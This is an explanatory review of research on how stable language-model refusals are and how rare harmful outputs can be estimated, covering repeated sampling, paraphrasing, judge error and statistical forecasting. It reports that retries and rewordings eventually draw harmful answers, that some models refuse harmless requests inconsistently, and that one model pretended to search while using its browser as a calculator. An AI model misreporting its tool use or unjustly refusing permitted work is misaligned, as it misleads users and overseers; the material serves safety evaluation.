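The work on PredictaBoard and the demand scales covers only whether answers are correct, although both groups suggest extending their methods to safety. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested how well models predict their own refusals of individual requests. Gondil showed each model a request, had it predict whether it would refuse and rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave it the same request in a new session. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and each had three wordings.

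The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. A request counts as "sometimes refused" if the model refused it 20–40% of the time, and as "usually refused" at 60–80%.

| Model | All requests | Sometimes refused | Usually refused | Predictions with top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 89.8 |
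| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

Easy cases, such as harmless questions that a model always answers, raise the overall accuracy considerably. Accuracy is much lower on the two middle groups, where the model responded one way to two of a request's three wordings and the opposite way to the third. Someone who knew the more common response to each of these requests and always predicted it would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

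Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. A developer could let these requests through and send the rest to a person. The same rule would work badly for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors with top confidence.

For safety, the direction of an error matters more than the total. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then complied. Some of those requests were borderline, so the answers were not necessarily harmful. But a developer relying on the predictions would have expected the model to refuse all 60. For GPT-5.2, 45 of 100 errors were of this kind.

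Gondil also concludes that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and complying. Three responses per request are too few to show this, because the measured share of refusals can only be none, a third, two thirds or all. The accuracy figures also depend on how partial refusals are counted. Gondil counted them as refusals, and counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 points.

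### Does a good prediction give assurance on one item?

When a well-calibrated assessor predicts a 95% chance of success, the model succeeds on about 95% of the items that receive this prediction. As with the 0.88 predicted by item response theory, this does not mean that the model succeeds in 95% of runs on each item, because calibration concerns only the success rate across the group.

An assessor that predicts success from an item's 19 demand ratings alone must make the same prediction for any two items with the same ratings, even if the model succeeds on one and fails on the other. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar phrasings of a question will usually receive the same ratings even when they lead to different answers. The assessor therefore cannot detect failures that depend on small changes in wording. Measuring the model's uncertainty on an item can help find fragile items, but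 this usually requires running the model.

Calibration error is also too coarse a measure for rare failures. Suppose an assessor predicts a 99.9% chance of refusal for each of 10,000 hazardous requests, and the model refuses 99% of them. The model gives 100 harmful answers when the assessor predicted ten, but the calibration error is only 0.9 points, lower than the 1.1 points for the demand ratings on familiar tasks.

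The prediction is weaker if someone deliberately looks for exceptions among the accepted items. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use an assessor to find a system's weak points, but they expect it to be more useful to safety researchers, who can use it to find and fix the same weaknesses before release.

An assessor is still useful to an evaluator who has thousands of requests and cannot run each one many times, because it can identify the doubtful ones to test repeatedly first. But a high predicted chance of success is a poor reason to skip repeated testing of a very dangerous request. The assessor may be wrong about that request, and a few dozen runs would reveal a frequent failure that the assessor missed.

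## How stable is a model's refusal of a particular hazardous request?

Most safety tests send each harmful request once and report the share that the model declines. One refusal is weak evidence about the next attempt. Let q be the per-request failure probability, the chance that one fixed request, sent once, gets a harmful answer. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k runs is

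1 − (1 − q)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure that has a 1% chance of occurring on each run (q = 1%). A single run will miss it 99% of the time, while 90 runs have about a 60% chance of exposing it.

### Twenty runs of each request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

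| Model | Share of answers that were refusals | Prompts whose label changed, all 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The refusal rate is a poor guide to stability here. Qwen 3 refused most often and also had the most prompts with changing labels, while Gemma refused least often and had the fewest. Labels varied most at temperature 1, even though full compliance was rarest there, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that very random sampling produces text too incoherent to be helpful.

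Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label between runs, but many of these changed only between refusal and partial compliance. If partial answers count as refusals, the figure falls to 11.4%, so on about one prompt in nine a model complied fully in some runs but not in others.

Larsen also found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single run was one of the five. A bigger problem is that the majority label is the wrong thing to measure for a hazardous request. If a model refuses four times and gives a harmful answer the fifth time, the majority label is "refusal", and any one of the four refusals counts as an accurate measurement. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, which is reasonable for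 a benchmark, but three runs would miss a failure with q = 5% about 86% of the time.

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. Of 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts, 20% of 30 misinformation prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts. Keywords determined the categories, so the counts are rough. The first three categories alone imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than the roughly 125 that Larsen reports for Llama over the whole set, but these errors matter little given the large gap between copyright and the other categories.

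The overall figure of 18% to 28% is therefore a poor guide to the most serious requests, on which models may well be more consistent. Prompts containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" got slightly more consistent labels. But a prompt can count as stable even if four of its 20 answers are harmful, which would be a very bad result for a request about weapons. Even among the self-harm prompts, about one answer in 100 had a different label from the majority.

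Larsen estimates that a person would typically need only two attempts to get a model to comply. This estimate covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations that produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 runs. Twenty runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

### Ten thousand runs of each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* looked for these rarer failures. It used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks added to get past refusals. Five open models responded to each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small model trained to judge harmfulness scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

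| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one greedy run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the greedy run flagged five requests and the repeated runs flagged about 232. For Olmo, the counts were one and 56. The temperature changed as well as the number of runs, so some requests that look safe in a greedy run may fail fairly often at temperature 1.

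The right-hand column also counts a request that gets one harmful answer in 10,000 runs the same as one that gets 5,000. So the 74.0% means that, for most of these requests, a sufficiently persistent person would eventually get an answer the judge considers harmful. It does not mean that Llama usually complies.

The ranking of models depended on the number of runs. With few runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 runs per request the order had reversed. To see how this can happen, suppose one model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 10 requests, another has a 0.1% chance on each of 200 requests, and both always refuse everything else. If an evaluator sends each request once, the first model fails on one request on average and the second on 0.2. After 1,000 runs of each request, the first has failed at least once on all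 10 and the second on about 126 of its 200.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores on a shallow test (three runs per prompt at temperature 0) could have substantially different failure rates under heavier sampling. The failure rates include gibberish and answers that the judge could not classify, so some of the difference may be unrelated to harm.

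### Ordinary rewording

All these results come from requests whose wording was fixed. The 10,000-run study also had another model, Grok 3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no instruction to make them more persuasive. Grok declined to paraphrase four requests about biosecurity, which left 309 requests. The researchers then estimated q for every paraphrase, using a statistical shortcut for probabilities too small to measure by counting.

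Rewording a request often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one published example, Qwen 2.5 7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of answering the original request harmfully and a 45% chance with the worst of its 25 paraphrases.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers directly tested 100 requests. They sent each original 100 times and its worst paraphrase 100 times, and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer.

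| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

This check shows how widely q varies between wordings that an ordinary user might choose. It doesn't show that paraphrasing makes a request more dangerous on average, because the worst of 25 paraphrases will usually be more dangerous than the original even if the average paraphrase isn't. Some of the variation may come from changes in content. The researchers describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent, but at least one published example leaves out part of the original request.

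The stability of a refusal also depends on the kind of request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, made small changes to requests that the models had refused. For some requests for text, such as ransom notes, more than 20% of the refusals changed. No refusals of requests for executable malware changed in either model. That is encouraging, but the study tried only a limited set of rewordings, and others might still work.

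### How much of this could be judge error?

Repeating a request gives the judge more chances to flag a safe answer as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 runs is 63%. It would therefore flag about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen 2.5 7B.

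*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* lists judge error as a limitation, but reports neither a human check of the flagged answers nor a false-alarm rate for its judge.

The Olmo result is some evidence that false alarms do not explain all of the flags for Llama 3.1 8B. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had a flag after 10,000 runs. Even if every one of those flags was a mistake, a uniform false-alarm rate could not be much above one in 50,000 runs. The same rate would flag only about 18% of requests for Llama, far short of the 74.0% observed. But the false-alarm rate may differ between models, because a judge may classify Olmo's style of refusal more accurately than Llama's.

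*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to doubt the StrongREJECT judge's labels. People read 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the scores fits the counts. The human reviewers used a fairly broad definition of harmful, which included partial compliance and even instructions that would not work.

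The 22% does not apply directly to the 10,000-run experiment, because many of the checked answers were responses to deliberate attacks, which can produce garbled text. If it did, and the judge's errors were independent, a request with one flagged answer would have a 22% chance of including a real failure, one with five would have a 70% chance, and one with ten would have a 91% chance. The most doubtful requests are those with only one or two flags in 10,000 runs. Additional flags are weaker evidence of a real failure if the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake on similar answers.

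The rewording results depend on the same judge. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest estimated harm may also favour wordings whose safe answers the judge wrongly rates as harmful, and new runs would not remove that error.

Better evidence that repetition uncovers real failures comes from a smaller experiment. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. In their single-run test, none of their three automated judges had flagged any of the 50. With 100 runs, the results depended heavily on the judge:

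| Judge | Requests with at least one flagged answer |
|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen 3 30B, following StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |
| Informal human reading | about 42% |

The phrase search counts every answer without a listed refusal phrase, including incoherent text that repeats words from the request. The human figure comes from one researcher's subjective judgement. Even so, judge error is unlikely to explain a rise from none of 50 requests to about 21. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that, in tests of deliberate attacks, correcting for false alarms with human labels reduced the effect of repeated sampling in some settings but did not remove it.

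Larsen's results also rely on model judges, with no human labels. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled about 35,000 answers from two of the tested models and agreed on 89.1%. That sounds high, but most of the answers were plain refusals, and two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this chance level:

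kappa = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges agreed less on the answers that matter most, those labelled as full compliance. At least one judge gave this label to 3,453 answers, but the judges agreed on only 1,417 of them (41%).

When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Most of the instability therefore does not come from disagreement between the judges, although both could make some of the same errors.

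Haiku, the judge, also labelled identical responses inconsistently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text in all five runs on 154 prompts, and Haiku's labels varied on nine of them (5.8%). Qwen's overall rate of label changes at temperature 0 was 9.2%. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it caused more than half of those changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, Haiku's labels varied on only one of the 643 prompts where the text was identical in all five runs.

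### Unstable refusals of harmless requests

A model can also refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one, then accept a close paraphrase. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 such requests, mostly paraphrases of one another. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them.

For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused and accepted texts, for example in how well it predicted the words. A refusal counted as confused if its average score was at least 0.75. Mistral's refusals were confused 40.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Qwen's.

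Much of this hundredfold gap comes from the choice of cut-off. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, so the cut-off lies just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported spreads, lowering the cut-off to 0.70 would give roughly 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. The measure suggests that two models with the same refusal rate can draw the line between refusing and answering in different ways, but it doesn't count how often a paraphrase reverses a refusal or show how often users would notice.

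Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", a method that can be badly wrong. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared a similar search with the verdicts of two judge models on 7,664 prompts. The search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% compared with 11.5%.

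In August 2026, whenever a recent commercial model refused a prompt from outside the harmful part of the collection, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. Among prompts with enough undisputed labels, Opus 5 gave a mix of refusals and non-refusals across the four repeats for 10.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol for 1.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 15.0%.

So most of these mistaken or overcautious refusals were fairly stable, but the percentages are very uncertain. The two judges tended to disagree on borderline answers, and other reasonable ways of handling those disagreements put Sol's share between 1.1% and 29.1%. Jordan advises against using the figures to rank the models. The figures also leave out prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times, even though that behaviour is clearly inconsistent.

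### Frontier models and hazardous requests

No published study appears to give comparable results for a frontier model on hazardous requests. Larsen, Nguyen and colleagues, and the 10,000-run study all tested small open models. Jordan sent each model the collection's 601 harmful prompts only once. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 and other models on 200 harmful prompts, with one response to each. Gondil's work on predicting refusals covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 but used only three wordings of each request.

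Jordan's single runs include the 313 StrongREJECT requests from the 10,000-run experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 97.4% of them. Opus 5 refused 80.8% itself, and a separate filter stopped another 16.3%. Opus 5 answered the remaining nine or so at least partly, or the judges disagreed about them. But Llama 3.1 8B also looked safe in a single run, giving harmful answers to only 1.6% of the same requests. The frontier models' refusals could be far more stable than Llama's, but one run per request cannot show whether they are.

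The researchers tested the open models without filters, so the results are even harder to extrapolate to systems that use them. If a filter always classifies the same text the same way, repeating a blocked request will not get it through, but rewording it might.

Outside researchers also have difficulty collecting the missing data. The shortcut for estimating small probabilities requires a model's internal parameters, which companies do not release for their leading commercial models. Repeating a request needs only ordinary access, but it means sending thousands of hazardous requests to a company that monitors for them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries to them for judging had often led to suspended accounts.

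## How can rare failures be estimated from a limited test?

A model that refuses every request in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. The highest plausible rate depends on the number of trials and on how the evaluator chose the requests.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws n requests at random from a population, sends each one once and gets no harmful answers. If the average failure rate over the population is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

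(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on that rate. This result is known as the rule of three.

After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%. The upper bound on the rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator would then need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach one in a million.

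The same arithmetic shows which failures a test is likely to find. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's models answer about 100,000 public conversations. They note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

The rule covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

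### Many runs of a few requests

An evaluator might try to reach 3 million trials by sending 300 requests 10,000 times each. If none of the runs fails, the bound on the failure rate depends on what it is meant to cover.

| What the bound covers | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| The average over these 300 requests | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each of these 300 requests | 3 in 10,000 |
| The average over the population they came from | 1 in 100 |

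Repeating each request gives no better bound for the population than sending it once. If 0.5% of the requests in the population always fail, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. All 3 million runs could then pass, even though the true failure rate is 5,000 times one in a million. The repeated runs are independent tests of the same 300 requests, but they provide no information about requests outside the sample.

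The repeated runs are useful when the requests on the list matter in themselves, because the runs put an upper bound of 0.03% on each request's failure probability, at least for the exact wordings and settings tested.

### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers met these limits long ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

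Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

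Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the tester starts with no information and the software runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that the hourly failure rate is below 3/t after t failure-free hours, which is again the rule of three.

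A tester with a strong prior belief can end up much more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the belief, not the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester runs software for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To conclude this, the tester essentially has to believe it from the start.

A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts, and the tester has no other information, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12.

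Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures suggested that the program would be reliable enough for flight after 23 fixes. But even if the trend continued that far, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

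Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and simultaneous failures were far more common than independence would predict. In one of their examples, independence predicts a simultaneous failure about once in 10 billion hours and the true rate is once in 10 million, but even a 100-year test would probably find no simultaneous failures and so would not reveal the difference.

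Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. This between-item variation matters whenever a developer puts one safeguard behind another. Suppose a model answers 1% of hazardous requests, and a separate filter misses 1% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.01% of requests get past both safeguards. If both fail on the same requests, 1% get past. The developer has to test the two safeguards together to learn which figure is closer to the true rate.

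Language models are much easier to test many times than flight software. A short answer takes seconds and many copies can run at once, so 3 million runs are feasible. But language models also receive billions of requests a day. Even at one billion, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day.

The evaluator also needs requests that represent real use, and getting them is often harder than running them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a failure rate measured in one environment does not predict the rate in another. An evaluator who found no failures in 3 million ordinary conversations would therefore learn little about how often the model fails when people deliberately try to get hazardous information.

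### What happens when people retry

Even when a test finds failures, the average failure rate doesn't show how often someone who keeps trying could get one. The expected share of requests that fail at least once in k tries is the average, over all requests, of 1 − (1 − q)^k, the formula from the previous section.

The table compares three sets of requests, each with an average failure rate of 1%. The left and right columns correspond to models A and B in the first section.

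| Tries per request | Every request fails 1% of the time | A tenth of requests fail 10% of the time | 1% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

If every request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, getting one takes 100 tries on average, so a developer could make this harder by limiting retries or suspending accounts after repeated refusals. If instead 1% of requests always produce a harmful answer, they do so on the first try. Limiting retries would then be useless, and the developer would have to find those requests.

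Repeated runs on a sample of requests can distinguish these patterns, but the sample is unlikely to include the worst requests. If only one request in 100,000 reaches a given failure probability, a test of 1,000 requests will seldom include such a request.

### Extrapolating to the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how bad the worst request will be among many more requests than the evaluator has tested. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers and insurers use to estimate the size of floods and other rare events.

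1. **Measure.** Estimate the failure probability q of each request in the test.
2. **Transform.** Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in a thousand are clearly different.
3. **Fit a line.** Take the ten requests with the highest scores. For each one, find the share S of tested requests that score at least as high. Then fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores.
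4. **Extrapolate.** The worst of n requests should have a score that about one request in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign for b.)
5. **Convert back.** The forecast for the worst request is q = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest failure probability is 10^−4 and the highest is 10^−3, with those in between falling on a line connecting the two. As the share of requests with at least a given failure probability falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests.

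| Number of requests | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The straight line depends on an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail gives a straight line. They support this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and by noting that the resulting forecasts are often accurate. They suggest that later work should check which type fits best in each case.

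### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used small samples of these to forecast how bad the worst request in larger samples would be, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before their final training.

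In tests that used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

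Over all sample sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. An evaluator can therefore treat an alarming forecast as a warning that worse requests probably exist, but should be wary of a reassuring one.

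The main experiments also used a narrow definition of failure. To avoid running every request thousands of times, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence. The same information worded differently did not count, so these probabilities can be far lower than the probability that the model would give any harmful answer at all.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 or 500 times on each of 10,000 requests and counted the answers that contained a key word. Their forecasts for the worst request were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that the worst new request would be no worse than the worst tested one. When no tested request had failed more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. But they extrapolated to at most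 100 times as many requests, and the failures were common enough to appear within a few hundred runs.

All the forecasts assume that the requests in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same collection, so they did not test what happens when this assumption fails. It is likely to fail with attackers, who can change their requests after seeing what works, and with users who find new uses for a model. The researchers also never made forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but checking this would be too expensive.

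Even a perfect forecast would not identify the request most likely to fail. If it predicts that one request in 100,000 will fail at least 2% of the time, the developer knows that such requests exist but still has to find them.

### Importance sampling

The extreme-value method needs the failure probability of each tested request, and measuring small probabilities by repetition is slow. If a request fails once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who runs it 500 times has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure.

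*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the source of the 10,000-run experiment in the previous section, uses importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed. The evaluator collects answers from a comparison model that gives harmful answers more often than the target model, then corrects for the difference.

Let T(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x to a request, and C(x) the probability that the comparison model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The evaluator collects k answers, x_1 to x_k, from the comparison model and calculates

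estimate of q = (1/k) × [h(x_1)T(x_1)/C(x_1) + … + h(x_k)T(x_k)/C(x_k)].

Each harmful answer from the comparison model is weighted by the target model's probability of giving it divided by the comparison model's. Suppose the target model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 runs and the comparison model gives the same answers once in ten, with each answer 1,000 times less likely from the target. In 500 runs, the comparison model will give about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the target model's actual rate.

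The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability. The comparison model gives answer x with probability C(x), and the answer then contributes h(x)T(x)/C(x). Multiplying the two cancels C(x) and leaves h(x)T(x). Adding this up over all possible answers gives

sum of T(x)h(x) = q.

This works only if the comparison model has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the target model could give.

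In tests on five open models, the method matched the results of 10,000 direct runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction is much smaller than in the example above because real answers have very different weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the estimate.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose the target model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a certain kind of harmful answer, and the comparison model has a one-in-a-million chance. An evaluator who collects 500 answers from the comparison model will almost always see none of this kind and estimate a probability of zero. About once in 2,000 attempts, one will appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to 20%. Over many attempts, the estimates average out to the correct value. The researchers reduce the risk of a false zero by choosing the comparison model carefully,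 but they can't rule it out for a kind of harmful answer they have never seen.

Direct runs can check the method only for failures that are not too rare. One harmful answer in 10,000 runs is consistent with a true probability from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful answers in 10,000 runs, where importance sampling would be most useful. For one request to the model Phi-4, the paper reports a failure probability of 5 × 10^−12. Nobody could check this by counting failures, because a 95% chance of seeing even one would require about 600 billion runs.

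The estimates also depend on the judge, since h(x) is the judge's verdict, and they apply to one exact wording. The researchers therefore used estimates for many wordings to forecast the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

A random 30% of the paraphrases described in the previous section was enough to reliably predict the worst failure probabilities in the other 70%. However, the split appears to have been between paraphrases, not between the original requests. If so, nearly every request in the second group also had paraphrases in the first, which makes prediction easier than for entirely new requests. This formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst request tested, because F(τ) is already 1 there.

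### Forecasts compared with real deployments

Developers can check a forecast against what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They made their forecasts with the method described earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a new model rewrites the last response in past conversations and an automatic grader counts the violations.

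Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were compared with real rates in 20 categories of bad behaviour, such as harassment and lying about tool use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

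Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Without this source of error, the largest miss was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic. But a developer about to release a model can't tell which forecast will be 21 times too low.

The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. They were closer to the real rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more useful where behaviour had changed, beating the simple assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

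The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not made entirely in advance, because Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after the model's release, though before looking at the real rates. The same grader marked the simulated and real responses, so comparing them cannot reveal failures that the grader always misses.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast failure rates for five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for failures involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in those older conversations.

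These studies tested forecasts of failures that are rare but common enough to count, mostly between one and a few hundred per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of that size would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of any one kind. They claim a higher bound of 0.003% because they assume the audit might overlook a behaviour that appears fewer than ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once.

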